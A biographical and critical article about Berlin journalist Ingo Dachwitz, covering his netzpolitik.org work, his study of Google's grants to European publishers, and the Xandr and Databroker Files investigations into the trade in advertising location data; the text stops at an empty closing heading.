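# Ingo Dachwitz: communication scientist and netzpolitik.org editor

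## Education, career and public roles

Ingo Dachwitz is a German communication scientist, author and journalist based in Berlin. Since 2016 he has been an editor at netzpolitik.org, a non-profit news site on digital rights and technology policy, and he co-hosts its podcast, Off/On. His longer works, almost all of them collaborations, are a study of Google's payments to the press, a series of investigations into the trade in advertising data, and a book on what he and his co-author call digital colonialism.

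His most recent publication is a 39-minute podcast episode from 5 December 2026, *„Hey Leute, wir brauchen übrigens noch fast 500.000 Euro“* ("Hey folks, by the way, we still need almost 500,000 euros") (Dachwitz, 2026). In it, he asks two colleagues how netzpolitik.org sets its donation target and what happens if donations fall short. The episode is fairly typical of a job in which reporting, explaining the reporting and asking readers to pay for it overlap.

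Dachwitz took a bachelor's degree in media management in 2011 and a master's degree in media and political communication in 2015, according to KrimDok's *Dachwitz, Ingo*, an entry in the University of Tübingen's criminology library catalogue. The librarians list their source only as "Internet", so the dates may well come from something he wrote about himself. Communication science, the field of his second degree, is the study of media, journalism and public communication using social science methods such as surveys, interviews and the systematic coding of texts. In Germany, people with such a degree often call themselves communication scientists whether or not they work at a university. Dachwitz uses the title in this looser sense, since his main job has been in a newsroom and a trade-union foundation published his largest piece of research.

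There is little information about Dachwitz from before 2016, and most of it concerns the Protestant church. The KrimDok entry links him to the national association of Protestant youth organisations and to the regional church for Berlin, Brandenburg and Silesian Upper Lusatia, but gives no dates.

### The site he works for

Markus Beckedahl founded netzpolitik.org as a blog in 2002 and led it until July 2022. Anna Biselli and Daniel Leisegang have run it since then as joint editors-in-chief.

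The site owes much of its present size to a criminal case that began the year before Dachwitz joined. In 2015 the reporter Andre Meister published internal documents about plans by Germany's domestic intelligence service to expand its internet surveillance. The federal prosecutor general opened a treason investigation against Meister and Beckedahl. Journalists, politicians and ordinary citizens protested, the justice minister forced the prosecutor into retirement, and the authorities dropped the case. The trade magazine *Journalist* (2018) called netzpolitik.org the winner of the affair, which had raised its reputation and brought in donations for its then small newsroom.

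The registered association netzpolitik.org e. V. owns the site. Its statutes (*Satzung*, 2026) require it to pursue only charitable purposes, spend its money on them and give none of it to its members. One of those purposes is to inform consumers, and under the statutes, reporting is one way to do this.

Readers gave netzpolitik.org 218,843 euros in the third quarter of 2026, just under 96 per cent of its income of 228,638 euros, according to the site's financial report, *Unsere Einnahmen und Ausgaben und Druck im Kessel* (2026) ("Our income and spending and pressure in the boiler"). Most of the rest came from sources such as the web shop and fees from press-clipping services. The site spent 297,053 euros in the same quarter, including 232,571 euros on staff.

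The association plans for a quarterly gap of some 68,000 euros because, according to Dachwitz, about 40 per cent of the year's donations arrive at the end of the year. At the end of September donations were only 222 euros above plan for the year to date, and without a single gift of 15,000 euros they would have been well below it. On 21 November Dachwitz's colleague Reuter (2026) wrote in *Die Woche, in der wir Dich brauchen* ("The week in which we need you") that about 440,000 euros were still missing. Early in December the counter on the site stood at roughly 340,000 euros.

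A German *Redakteur*, translated here as "editor", is a staff journalist who researches and writes as well as editing, and need not be in charge of anyone. In the year Dachwitz started, Beckedahl described a loose division of labour to forum.lu (2016), the website of a Luxembourg magazine. Permanent staff covered the day's news, while regular freelancers wrote when something came up in their special field and they had time. Anyone with access to the publishing system could choose any subject with a digital side, so an article on welfare policy alone would not qualify. The newsroom's output is modest by the standards of a daily newspaper, with 16 texts published in the week of Reuter's appeal.

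### Reporting and campaigning

netzpolitik.org reports on digital rights and also argues for them, and it makes no effort to hide the second activity. Its 2026 fundraising campaign runs under the slogan "Die Hütte brennt. Wir gehen rein." (roughly, "The house is on fire. We're going in."). In the same financial report that sets out the quarter's income, the association accuses the federal government of arming the surveillance state and cutting off civil society's air. Leisegang, who shares the top editorial post, is also one of the two people responsible for the donation campaigns.

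Critics of this kind of journalism have a serious point: readers who fear surveillance pay for a newsroom that looks for it. This gives the newsroom a reason to pursue stories that confirm the fear, and less reason to spend a month on a police power that turned out to be useful or a data company that kept to the law. The selection of stories may lean one way even if every article is accurate. A second worry is the ties between reporters and the groups they cover. The author note in *Medienmäzen Google* (2020), a study of Google and the press that Dachwitz wrote with his colleague Alexander Fanta, lists him as a member of Digitale Gesellschaft, an association that campaigns for civil rights on the internet. He therefore belonged to a group that takes sides on laws he writes about, though he met the minimum expectation of disclosing it.

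On *netzpolitik.org in English*, the editors write, "We see ourselves as a journalistic website, but we are not neutral." They commit themselves to digital freedoms and to putting those freedoms into political practice. On the donation page, *Spenden* (2023), they stress their independence, saying that everything is free to read, there is no advertising, and the staff owe nothing to anyone except their ideals and their readers. In an earlier interview with forum.lu, Beckedahl said that everyone on the team had political opinions, but that the site had decided from the start to concentrate on internet policy. The interviewer remarked that the site was hardly unpolitical and asked what one should call it.

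Openness of this sort answers the charge of deception but does little about bias in the choice of stories. The argument from independence may even make that problem worse, because ideals and like-minded readers are what would bias that choice. The newsroom's habit of publishing original documents is a better defence, because readers can check its articles against them.

In June 2026, Dachwitz marked twenty years of Germany's freedom of information act, which gives people a right to see official records, with the article *Transparenz nicht schwächen, sondern ausbauen* (2026) ("Don't weaken transparency, expand it"). It reports that Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal commissioner for data protection and freedom of information, wants a broader transparency law and warns against playing security off against democratic participation. Dachwitz attributes the demand to her in the opening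 lines, but the headline states it without quotation marks, as if it were the site's own. By December, the notes to his podcast described the government's plans as an "attack" on the act.

None of this is a reason to discount his findings, but it does suggest trusting some parts of his work more than others. Where he relies on documents or data sets, other people can check him, and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk worked on the same material in the largest investigations. His commitments are likely to have the most influence on which subjects he chooses and which political remedies he favours.

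### Church and government

Dachwitz was a youth delegate to the 12th synod of the Evangelical Church in Germany (EKD), the federation of the country's Lutheran, Reformed and United regional churches. The synod debates the church's positions, passes church law and approves the budget. Its 12th term began in 2015. By 2020 Dachwitz also sat in the EKD's social ethics chamber, according to the author note in Dachwitz and Fanta. The chambers were committees of outside experts and church people who advised the leadership and drafted its statements on public questions.

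His subject there was probably the ethics of digital technology, the field in which the church sought his expertise according to *Digitaler Kolonialismus*, the German Non-Fiction Prize's page on his book. The page's short biography also lists the Federal Chancellery, which serves the head of government and coordinates the ministries, among those who consulted him, but gives no date, committee or result. Biographies of nominated authors are meant to recommend them, and "sought his expertise" could mean a standing advisory role or a single conversation, so the claim is weak evidence. If the role was substantial, it would also raise a mild form of the question about Digitale Gesellschaft, since he covers the government's digital policy.

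His connection with the church has continued since he held these offices. He wrote the book with Sven Hilbig, who works on digital and trade policy at Bread for the World, the development agency of Germany's Protestant churches.

### Podcast and talks

Dachwitz is one of the regular voices on Off/On, the podcast of the whole newsroom. In its "Off The Record" strand, staff members talk about how their stories came about. Dachwitz's *Wo Palantir in Europa Geschäfte macht* (2026) ("Where Palantir does business in Europe"), from 14 November, is a good example. Biselli explains how she and journalists from across Europe traced the customers of Palantir, an American company that sells software for data analysis and surveillance, and the difficulties of publishing jointly with very different newsrooms. Dachwitz and his colleague Sebastian Meineck also discuss a new publication about data brokers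 that left them dissatisfied. Such conversations give listeners some way to judge the work, which makes them relevant to the argument about advocacy too. The December episode is closer to fundraising, though Dachwitz raises the awkward question of failure with the people who run the campaign. The three also answer listeners' questions about a European alternative to PayPal and democratic control of AI.

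Outside the newsroom, Dachwitz chairs discussions on digital policy and organises civic education events. In December 2023 he spoke at the Chaos Communication Congress, the annual gathering of the Chaos Computer Club, Europe's best-known association of hackers. His talk, "Die Akte Xandr" ("The Xandr file"), dealt with the advertising-data industry. In 2026 he was a guest on the podcast of re:publica, a large Berlin conference on digital society. The episode, *Das Geschäft mit unseren Daten mit Ingo Dachwitz* ("The business with our data"), belongs to a special series on digital civil society, which the Mercator foundation supports. Beckedahl, who founded Dachwitz's employer, netzpolitik.org, interviewed him. The conversation is a useful introduction to the data investigations, but it does not test them.

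### Data, power and the digital public sphere

Dachwitz writes and speaks about "data, power and the digital public sphere", according to the Center for Life Ethics' *Ingo Dachwitz*, a biography on the website of a University of Bonn institute. CCC's *Ingo Dachwitz*, his speaker profile for the hackers' congress, gives a longer and more concrete list: the protection and abuse of personal data, internet advertising, the online side of election campaigns, lobbying, transparency, rules for platforms, and far-right extremism among police officers. The last subject seems to stretch Beckedahl's rule about the digital side.

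Dachwitz mostly uses "data" to mean the traces that people leave when they use phones, apps and websites. Power is then a matter of who collects those traces, who may buy them and who can refuse. The public sphere is where citizens learn about common affairs and argue over them. In the 2020 author note, Dachwitz refers to its "digital structural change", a phrase that will remind German readers of the title of a 1962 book by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas argued that commercial mass media had turned a debating public into an audience. The corresponding digital question is what happens to the public sphere once a few companies run the search engines and social networks through which most people find their news.

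The term "surveillance capitalism" connects the three themes. The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff popularised it as a name for business built on collecting data about people's behaviour to predict and influence it. An app records where a phone is and what its owner taps on. Companies combine such records into a profile and estimate what the person is likely to buy, click on or believe. Advertisers pay to reach the people whose profiles look promising. Because more data should yield better estimates, every company in the chain has a reason to collect more than its own service needs. The collection is easy to document, but it is much harder to establish whether the predictions are good enough to steer anyone, and some critics think the term relies too heavily on the advertising industry's boasts.

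Dachwitz occasionally teaches the political economy of digital media at university level, according to both the 2020 note and Westend Verlag's *Kurzbiografien*, the author biographies in a later collection of essays. Political economy here means the study of how ownership, money and market power shape what media produce. Many scholars in the field are openly critical of capitalism. Contributors to the essay collection include several founders of Germany's Network for Critical Communication Studies, one of whom, Manfred Knoche, describes his own research as a critique of capitalism.

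Freie Universität Berlin's *Assistant Lecturers* page lists Dachwitz under the Media Effects division of its communication institute, with his netzpolitik.org e-mail address but no course titles or dates. The listing fits occasional teaching alongside a newsroom job better than an academic career. The division is a slightly odd place for him, because media effects research examines how messages affect their audiences, while political economy starts with money. His first long study also started with money, looking at publishers that had accepted millions of euros from Google.

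## The study of Google's payments to the press

In October 2020 Dachwitz and Fanta published *Medienmäzen Google* ("Google, patron of the media"), a study of what Google paid European news publishers and whether the money endangered the independence of the German press. They contributed equally to the study.

The idea for the study came from a stipend Fanta received from Google. In 2017 the company paid for him to spend six months at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford and then work in the digital product department of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Swiss newspaper. Dachwitz and Fanta wanted to know what Google gained from this, and in 2018 they published a series of articles on the subject. The study extends the data they gathered for those articles.

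The Otto Brenner Foundation, which belongs to the metalworkers' union IG Metall, and the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) paid for the research. In Otto Brenner Stiftung's *Neue DGB/OBS-Studie* (2020), the press release for the study, the DGB's chairman called on the media to stop a "dangerous" development, so this study also had a funder with views on its subject. Dachwitz and Fanta argue that money can influence people even when the donor asks for nothing, and that should apply to unions too. But the two researchers named their funders and put the project list, the questionnaire and the interview guides online, so readers can check much of the work.

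### How the fund came about

Around 2010, European publishers were losing advertising income while Google's was growing fast, and they asked politicians for help. German publishers wanted an ancillary copyright, a right to charge search engines for showing short extracts of articles. In France there was talk of taxing online advertising, and the government later announced an ancillary copyright as well. Google threatened to drop French sites from its search results. In February 2013 it settled with President François Hollande on a 60-million-euro fund for innovation at French publishers.

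Two years later Google extended the model to the rest of Europe as the Digital News Initiative (DNI), with a budget of 150 million euros. The initiative offered journalists free training and gave selected publishers a working group on Google's products. Most of the money went into an innovation fund, which paid for technical projects but not for articles. Applicants could ask for up to 50,000, 300,000 or one million euros.

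The study's best-known figure, more than 200 million euros for European media since 2013, comes from these two budgets. The grants themselves totaled slightly less, about 56 million euros in France and 141 million from the DNI fund.

### Where the money went

Google published a short description of each DNI project but only a size range for most grants. Dachwitz and Fanta used software to collect the descriptions, built a database of 645 projects and then asked recipients how much they had received. They established the exact sum for 295 projects. Some of the other recipients cited business secrets or a duty of confidentiality to Google, although the fund's terms contain no such duty.

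Google reports that it received 5,154 applications, funded 662 projects (12.8 per cent) and paid out 140.7 million euros. That is an average of about 212,500 euros per project. Germany, the largest recipient country, received 21.5 million euros for 92 projects (Google counts 93), or about 233,700 euros each, 10 per cent above the overall average. The study's foreword gives 92 as the number of German recipients, but that is the number of projects, and several publishers had more than one.

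Few grants were close to the average. About 42 per cent of the projects were prototypes that received at most 50,000 euros, while the 175 largest projects received nearly two thirds of the money. *Der Spiegel*, the only one of the ten largest German recipients to disclose the amounts of all its grants, got 689,116 euros for data analysis in football reporting and 850,000 euros for audio technology. The left-wing daily *taz* received 110,000 euros for a project to get readers to pay.

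According to the study's tables, commercial publishers ran 59 per cent of the projects and received 73 per cent of the money. Dachwitz and Fanta's English summary, *Google, the media patron* (2020), gives the share of money as 70 per cent. Non-profit and public service media together received 9 per cent, and the rest went to companies outside journalism, universities and individuals. Half of the funded organisations were founded in 1996 or earlier. Only four of the 28 large German grants went to regional publishers.

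For projects with unknown sums, the authors assumed 515,000, 200,000 or 40,000 euros, depending on the band. Multiplying out the tables suggests that they applied these rates to every project, even where they knew the real amount. Their total of 140.4 million euros is very close to Google's, so the rates are about right on average. But the close match does not show that the split between types of recipient is accurate, and the estimates for individual publishers are less reliable. For example, the authors suggest that the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* received around 1.5 million euros, but it had one grant of 500,000 and two of at most 300,000 each, which add up to no more than 1.1 million.

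The broad pattern holds despite these problems, but its cause is harder to establish because nobody outside Google knows which applicants were rejected. If most applications came from large commercial publishers, a neutral jury would also have given them most of the money. Dachwitz and Fanta concede a similar point about the imbalance between countries. They see no deliberate steering by Google and note that eight of the ten biggest newspaper markets are also among the top ten recipients. The fund's rules may have contributed too. Google covered at most 70 per cent of the cost of a medium-sized project, which favoured applicants with money of their own.

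The authors also somewhat understate how much money went to young organisations. They write in a marginal heading that there was hardly any money for start-ups, but organisations founded since 2010 ran 186 of the projects. At the study's flat rates, these organisations received about 30 million euros, a fifth of the total.

### Did it affect coverage?

To answer this question, Dachwitz and Fanta interviewed 14 managers and 11 journalists at German media in early 2020. They promised anonymity, partly because Germany has so few digital journalists that readers might recognise them. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees worked for outlets that had taken DNI money. More than half of the managers they approached declined, most often because they did not want to talk about Google in public.

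None of the 25 reported an attempt by Google to steer coverage, and the people at outlets without a grant had not even heard rumours of one. Most recipients praised the fund as quick and undemanding. One manager described a project that failed completely because somebody forgot to renew the Google cloud account that held the algorithm and its training data. Google was lenient, and the outlet later won another grant. Many managers said their projects would not have happened without the money. The staff at one small outlet had scruples, but concluded that the alternative was to "die the morally clean death".

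Several journalists were nevertheless uneasy. They spoke of a "corrupting closeness" and of bite inhibition, a dog's reluctance to bite someone it knows. One imagined colleagues going easy on a company that had paid for a great project. Others said a single grant did not worry them, but years of funding that jobs depended on would. At one outlet, reporters who covered Google also ran a project it funded, which is a clear conflict of interest whether or not it affected their coverage.

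The interviews are decent evidence against crude interference, because the 25 interviewees were promised anonymity and so had little reason to protect Google. They are much weaker evidence on self-censorship, because journalists may not notice it in themselves and most of those who raised it described a risk rather than something they had seen. A better test would compare what funded and unfunded outlets published about Google before and after the grants. The study doesn't make this comparison, though its authors recommend research on how coverage of the company has changed.

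### What did Google want?

Google's managers gave the authors an hour-long interview and written answers. Madhav Chinnappa, who built up the DNI, said that political pressure had in a way woken up the company, which had thought it was doing a lot of good and found itself misunderstood. He placed the funding "somewhere in the middle" between philanthropy and self-interest, because Google benefits when the news sites around it do well. Ludovic Blecher, who ran the fund, said that its rules strictly separated it from Google's business interests.

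The company also stressed that outside experts decided on the grants. The fund's council had eleven members: six from publishing, two from universities and three from Google. Dachwitz and Fanta reply that Google chose the council, could extend its members' terms and had to confirm its final decisions. The council also never voted on prototype projects, a point they do not mention. Google's fund staff approved these directly, and they made up four in ten projects but only about 8 per cent of the money.

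The documents on lobbying are more revealing than this argument about procedure. In June 2018 Chinnappa wrote to the publishers in the DNI working group that the planned European ancillary copyright would hinder the free flow of information. He suggested that those who cared about the subject could contact members of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Google also supported European Innovative Media Publishers, an association that campaigned against the new right. Almost all of the association's listed supporters had received DNI money. The study's English summary says Google admitted helping to set up the association, but the reply quoted in the study confirms only that Google supported it. Through freedom of information requests, the authors also obtained the European Commission's notes of a February 2018 meeting with Google, at which the company's representatives pointed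 to their partnership with publishers and warned against new regulation.

So Google used the initiative for lobbying, and one can reasonably infer that it created the initiative for that purpose. The French fund was openly part of a political settlement, and even Veit Dengler, who chaired the DNI council, called the initiative "also a PR instrument".

Dachwitz and Fanta went further in statements to the press, comparing the money to a pay-off for "an outflanked rival". This comparison fits the facts less well. In 2019 the publishers won their ancillary copyright at European level against Google's opposition, so if Google meant to buy them off, the grants failed on the issue that mattered most. Publishers did side with Google against stricter rules on tracking internet users, but they earn money from targeted advertising themselves and needed no grant to persuade them.

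### Six theses

The study closes with six theses:

1. Google's media funding is a strategic instrument for the company's own purposes.
2. The money makes journalists worry about a corrupting closeness.
3. The grants strengthen the economic imbalance between publishers.
4. Because Google pays for research and conferences, the industry is losing its ability to reflect on itself independently.
5. Google is trying to become the dominant technological platform for news.
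6. Google and the publishers must disclose the grants, and journalism needs alternatives to Google's money.

The claim about lost self-reflection is perhaps the most interesting, but it has the weakest support. Google has spent heavily in this area. It gave the Reuters Institute 8.47 million pounds over five years for the institute's annual report on digital news, and it has paid for about 50 fellowships in German newsrooms. But the authors name no study or conference panel that anyone dropped or softened for Google's sake. One interviewee even credited the company with bringing together German publishers who had isolated themselves from one another. Fanta also took Google's money and then investigated the company, which is awkward for the thesis.

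For the thesis about technology, the authors sent a questionnaire to 166 German media organisations. Only 22 completed it, in the first weeks of the pandemic, and the authors do not claim the results are representative. Eighteen of the 22 used Google tools such as Analytics to measure and manage how their articles reached readers, and 15 sold advertising through Google's networks. One manager objected that nobody asks print publishers to justify their dependence on paper suppliers. Other interviewees pointed out that a paper supplier does not compete with its customers or set the standards for their product.

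The authors want Google to publish every payment with its exact amount and the media to be open about what they receive. This demand is easy to accept, and the gaps in the authors' own database are the best argument for it.

They also propose public funding for media innovation, under public control. This would meet a real need, since many managers said they could not have afforded their projects without Google's money. But it would also replace one powerful donor with another that journalists are supposed to watch, and the study includes little about how to limit the state's influence.

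### After the study

The authors continued to report on Google's funding of the press. netzpolitik.org's topic page on the Google News Initiative lists later articles on Google's support for a pro-government newspaper in Rwanda and on YouTube grants of up to 50,000 dollars for individual journalists. Google announced the initiative, the DNI's worldwide successor, in 2018 with a budget of 300 million dollars. Only about a tenth of that was for projects that publishers chose themselves, and much of the programme promoted Google's products.

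*Presse und Plattformen* ("Press and platforms"), a 2023 chapter by Dachwitz and Fanta in a collection of critical media research, extends the account to the end of 2022. By then Google was paying publishers for content as well as giving them grants. Through News Showcase, it had promised a billion dollars worldwide over three years to media that select and present articles in Google News. Dachwitz and Fanta reported that large German publishers received low six-figure sums a month. Payments under the ancillary copyright were much smaller, at no more than a few hundred thousand euros a year even for large publishers. In France, where publishers were more united and the competition authority had fined Google 500 million euros, the *Le Monde* group alone got 1.5 million euros a year, according to a secret contract that netzpolitik.org obtained and published.

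From this they conclude that Google prefers favours to legal claims because it can control only the favours. The comparison with France makes this conclusion more persuasive than anything the original study said about motive, because it shows what publishers could get when they bargained together. In Germany, by contrast, some publishers accepted Google's terms while others, including Axel Springer, pursued a 420 million euro claim through a collecting society.

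Some older figures in the chapter are less reliable. It states that *Wirtschaftswoche*, *Handelsblatt* and the broadcaster Deutsche Welle probably each received more than two million euros from the DNI fund. But based on the grants listed in the study, Deutsche Welle can have received at most about 1.5 million euros and *Wirtschaftswoche* just under two million.

On policy, though, the chapter improves on the study. The authors now ask for funding that is transparent and independent of the state, particularly for non-profit journalism, and suggest paying for it by taxing the platforms properly. They also want publishers to share technology, ideally as open-source software, so that fewer of them need Google's.

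## Investigations of the trade in advertising data

Since 2023, Dachwitz has investigated the trade in personal data that targeted advertising depends on. Many publishers earn money from this advertising, but their readers rarely see the data trade. This is probably his best-known reporting. He has done most of it with other journalists, and his usual co-author is his colleague Sebastian Meineck. Since 2024 the two have worked with a team at Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR) that includes the journalists Rebecca Ciesielski, Katharina Brunner and Maximilian Zierer.

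### From an app to a data broker

A weather app needs its user's location, and the user gives it permission to access it. The developer can make money from this access by including code from a tracking company, which then receives the location directly. Many developers also sell advertising space by auction. While the app loads, an advertising platform sends bidders a description of the user, often including an approximate location. Dozens or even hundreds of companies may receive this description, including those that lose the auction, and some of them keep and sell it.

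Apple's and Google's operating systems give each phone an advertising ID so that advertisers can recognise it. A single location is worth little, but the ID makes location data valuable by linking records from the same phone. If the same ID appears in records from a weather app on Monday and a game on Tuesday, a buyer can put both locations on one map. Data brokers bundle and sell such records. Datarade, an online marketplace based in Berlin, introduces brokers to customers and collects a commission.

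The records contain no names, but a phone's owner usually lives where the phone is at night and works where it is during working hours. The home address narrows the search most, since thousands of people may work in the same ministry but very few of them live together. A buyer can then find the name on a doorbell, in the telephone directory or on a social media profile. This is easiest with detached houses and harder with large blocks of flats. Once the buyer has the name, the remaining location data shows where else that person went, including visits to a clinic or a party office.

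### The Xandr file

Dachwitz's first large story on the subject appeared on 8 June 2023 and dealt with labels rather than location data. Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher at the institute Cracked Labs, had found a spreadsheet on the website of Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft. He shared it with netzpolitik.org and The Markup, an American non-profit news site, and both published on the same day, according to Cracked Labs' *The Xandr File*. Xandr had linked to the spreadsheet from a public page for advertisers, so it was not a leak in the usual sense. Microsoft took it down after the journalists contacted the company and never answered their questions.

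The spreadsheet was from May 2021 and had 651,463 rows. Each row named an "audience segment", a group of people who probably share some characteristic, and which of 93 companies supplied it. Most segments were banal, and cars were the most common theme. But The Markup also found thousands of sensitive ones, covering illnesses, ethnicity, political views, visits to mosques and churches, and people who feel they "get a raw deal out of life" (*From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone*, 2023).

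About 40,000 segments mentioned EU countries, some 6,000 of them Germany, according to *The adtech industry tracks most of what you do on the Internet*, netzpolitik.org's English account. The segments covered groups such as "LGBT" people in Spain, strong Christian believers in Portugal and several groups of children under 16. The Berlin company Adsquare supplied more than 15,000 segments. The list also included subsidiaries of Deutsche Telekom and the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, and a small Swiss supplier belonging to the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

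The file is strong evidence of what companies offered for sale but much weaker evidence of what they knew, since it lists no individuals and gives no group sizes. netzpolitik.org's conclusion that the industry holds data on most EU citizens rests partly on a boast by Oracle, the largest supplier, that it had data on more than five billion people. The Markup pointed out that some rows are keyword lists that keep advertisements away from unwelcome topics, so the headline number somewhat overstates how many labels for people there are.

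The labels can also be wrong. A grocery chain had filed one reader of The Markup under "Tough Times", a group defined by the credit agency Experian, although he and his wife earned a decent living. Experian replied that it built its segments from anonymised and modelled data, never shared information about individuals and no longer offered the examples in question.

The story had at least one legal consequence. Berlin's data protection authority later found serious violations at an advertising company, which netzpolitik.org's topic page *Targeted Advertising* identifies as Adsquare.

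### Locations in Germany

In February 2024, netzpolitik.org and BR began the Databroker Files, an investigation based on the data themselves, which the Xandr file had not contained. The reporters used Datarade to contact Datastream Group, a broker in Florida, which sent them a free sample to advertise a subscription costing about 14,000 dollars a month. According to the July 2024 summary by Meineck and Dachwitz, the sample held 3.6 billion location records in Germany from about eight weeks at the end of 2023, with around 11 million advertising IDs.

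Journalists in the United States, Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland had already published similar investigations, and Eric van den Berg of the Dutch station BNR had also used Datarade. But nobody had shown the problem on this scale for Germany.

The first articles appeared on 16 July 2024. The team selected phones that had been located at sensitive sites, traced them to their owners' homes and identified several people through simple online searches. One held a senior security post at a federal ministry, and another worked for a German intelligence service. The reporters also found IDs in psychiatric clinics, brothels and prisons, according to heise online's *Trade in location data as a security risk*. netzpolitik.org invited readers to test whether their own phones were in the data.

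Some of the IDs and timestamps were false, so the data set probably covered fewer than 11 million phones. Brokers sometimes attach invented IDs to real locations to make a data set look bigger. The reporters disclosed the false entries, which affect the headline figures more than the identifications of individual people.

In November 2024 the team and the American magazine Wired published a joint investigation of military bases. Cameron and Mehrotra (2024), in *Anyone Can Buy Data Tracking U.S. Soldiers and Spies to Nuclear Vaults*, followed American personnel in Germany from their homes and their children's schools to the aircraft shelters at Büchel, a base believed to store nuclear weapons. Lawfare, an American site on security law, quoted the counts for Büchel, the Grafenwöhr training area and Ramstein.

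In January 2025 the team reported on another, smaller data set, with 380 million locations from 137 countries. It also named about 40,000 apps, which gave regulators something to investigate. Dachwitz and Meineck (2025) report in *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* that the responsible authority confirmed that WetterOnline, Germany's most popular weather app, had passed on precise locations without valid consent.

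There is less evidence about where the Florida broker got its data. The broker said that some of it came from Eskimi, a Lithuanian advertising company, which denies this. WIRED wrote that it remained unclear exactly how the data were collected and shared. The American think tank CSIS nevertheless states in *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation* that the journalists "found" a Lithuanian company had sold the data, although that claim rests on the broker's word.

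By this time the investigation had become international. The privacy association DVD (2026), reporting on a talk by Dachwitz, names Le Monde, 404 Media, Sweden's Dagens Nyheter, BNR and the public broadcasters of Norway and Switzerland as partners alongside Wired.

### Brussels

On 4 November 2025 the team published *Targeting the EU* with Le Monde, BNR and the Belgian newspaper L'Echo. The journalists had analysed two more free samples, together containing 278 million locations in Belgium from a few weeks of 2024 and 2025. They found the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. One was a top official in a unit under the Commission's president.

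They then contacted all five. Two confirmed that the data showed their homes, workplaces and movements, while some of the others said little or nothing. A journalist at L'Echo recognised his home and a holiday in the data. Shubham Kaushik, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, volunteered her advertising ID, which the team found in the data with only one location.

The counts for whole buildings are less informative. *Targeting the EU* treats hundreds of devices as belonging to EU staff in sensitive areas, but the Parliament and the Commission also receive visitors, journalists and lobbyists. Most of these devices left few traces, as a comparison with the German bases shows:

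| Site | Locations | Devices | Locations per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchel | 38,474 | up to 189 | about 204 |
| Grafenwöhr | 191,415 | up to 1,257 | about 152 |
| Ramstein | 164,223 | nearly 2,000 | about 82 |
| NATO headquarters | 9,600 | 543 | about 18 |
| European Parliament | 5,800 | 756 | about 8 |
| European Commission headquarters | 2,000 | 264 | about 8 |

Individual profiles can differ greatly from the average, and some of the Brussels profiles were detailed enough for the team to find five people. Still, eight points inside a building give little basis for following anyone, and the German data were much richer. The journalists reply that these were only free samples and that paying customers get a constant supply. The brokers do promise this, but the team did not buy a subscription to check.

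NATO said it was aware of the risk and had taken measures but would not describe them. It urged the reporters not to link any phone at its headquarters to a name. The Commission said it was "concerned" and gave its staff new guidance on the tracking settings of their devices.

### The state as a customer

Domestic authorities could also buy the data, as foreign intelligence services could. American immigration authorities have used location data from advertising for years, and the team wanted to know whether German agencies did the same. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, put the question to the federal government.

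In its answer, which the Bundestag published as *Nutzung von kommerziell erhältlichen personenbezogenen Daten* (2025) ("Use of commercially available personal data"), the government refused to give details about the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and an agency that develops technology for the security services. It would not tell members of parliament even in confidence, because suspects might adapt their behaviour. It did not rule out that buying personal data from brokers could be appropriate in individual cases. The detailed questions left out the intelligence services. The only purchaser the government named was the federal mapping agency, which spent 143,670 euros between 2021 and 2025. One of the agency's suppliers sells the addresses of doctors' surgeries.

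Dachwitz and Meineck (2025) reported this under the headline *Bundesregierung macht Datenkauf zum Staatsgeheimnis* ("Federal government makes data purchases a state secret"). The headline implies that such purchases took place, which the government had neither confirmed nor denied. The more important part of the article is a legal opinion in which the Bundestag's research service found no legal basis for such purchases by the two police forces and an unclear one for the intelligence services.

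The reporters learned more from the states. Christl and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, gave them a list of companies that turn advertising data into surveillance tools, which the reporters used in freedom of information and press requests to the police. Five states clearly denied using such data and nine refused to answer. Brandenburg and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern confirmed obtaining commercial data, as Dachwitz and Meineck (2026) reported in *Deutsche Polizei nutzt offenbar rechtswidrig Databroker* ("German police apparently use data brokers unlawfully") on 2 June.

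Brandenburg's police at first said only that they sometimes used "data brokers or other providers". Meineck (2026) reports in *Die Woche, als wir die Databroker-Debatte in die Bundesländer holten* ("The week we brought the data broker debate to the states") that they later said they had never obtained personal location data and had used sources such as credit agencies. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's police, by contrast, confirmed on further questioning that their data had included phone locations from the advertising industry. They would not say whether they had acquired the data themselves or used a service provider, and the reporters do not know whether any public money was paid.

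The investigation established that only one state police force used location data. The original article acknowledged that Brandenburg's data might not include locations, but this caveat was later dropped. In a question dated 5 June, reprinted in Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Rechtswidrige Standortnutzung aus Smartphone-Apps durch die Justiz in NRW* (2026), a member of North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament wrote that both forces had admitted using advertisers' data.

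The nine refusals are hard to interpret. Mark Zöller, a professor of police law in Munich, thinks they suggest that these forces have at least considered using such data. But police often decline to say whether they use a method even when they don't, although five states were willing to answer no.

### Places of worship

In October 2026, Dachwitz and Meineck (2026) reported in *Datenhändler gefährden Gläubige in Deutschland* ("Data brokers endanger believers in Germany") that they had found more than a million phone locations at places of worship, again in free previews. The figure counts locations, so the number of people is certainly smaller. Experts told the reporters that such data could help people planning religiously motivated violence.

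This was a warning, as is much of the series' reporting on danger. The reporters have shown that a stranger can use data that brokers give away to find out where an intelligence officer lives, but not that a hostile state bought these data or that anyone used them to attack a worshipper, blackmail an official or sabotage a base. The NATO research centre Stratcom had described the military risk in an earlier study, and a spokesperson for Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that studies covert threats, told the team it seemed "only logical" that China and Russia would acquire advertising data.

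The German government accepts that foreign services could use the data in this way, but notes in its answer to the Bundestag that they have always been able to follow people on foot. This is true for a single known target, but it is a poor reply to the main problem, because nobody can follow thousands of people on foot at once or find out that way where they were last autumn.

### What changed

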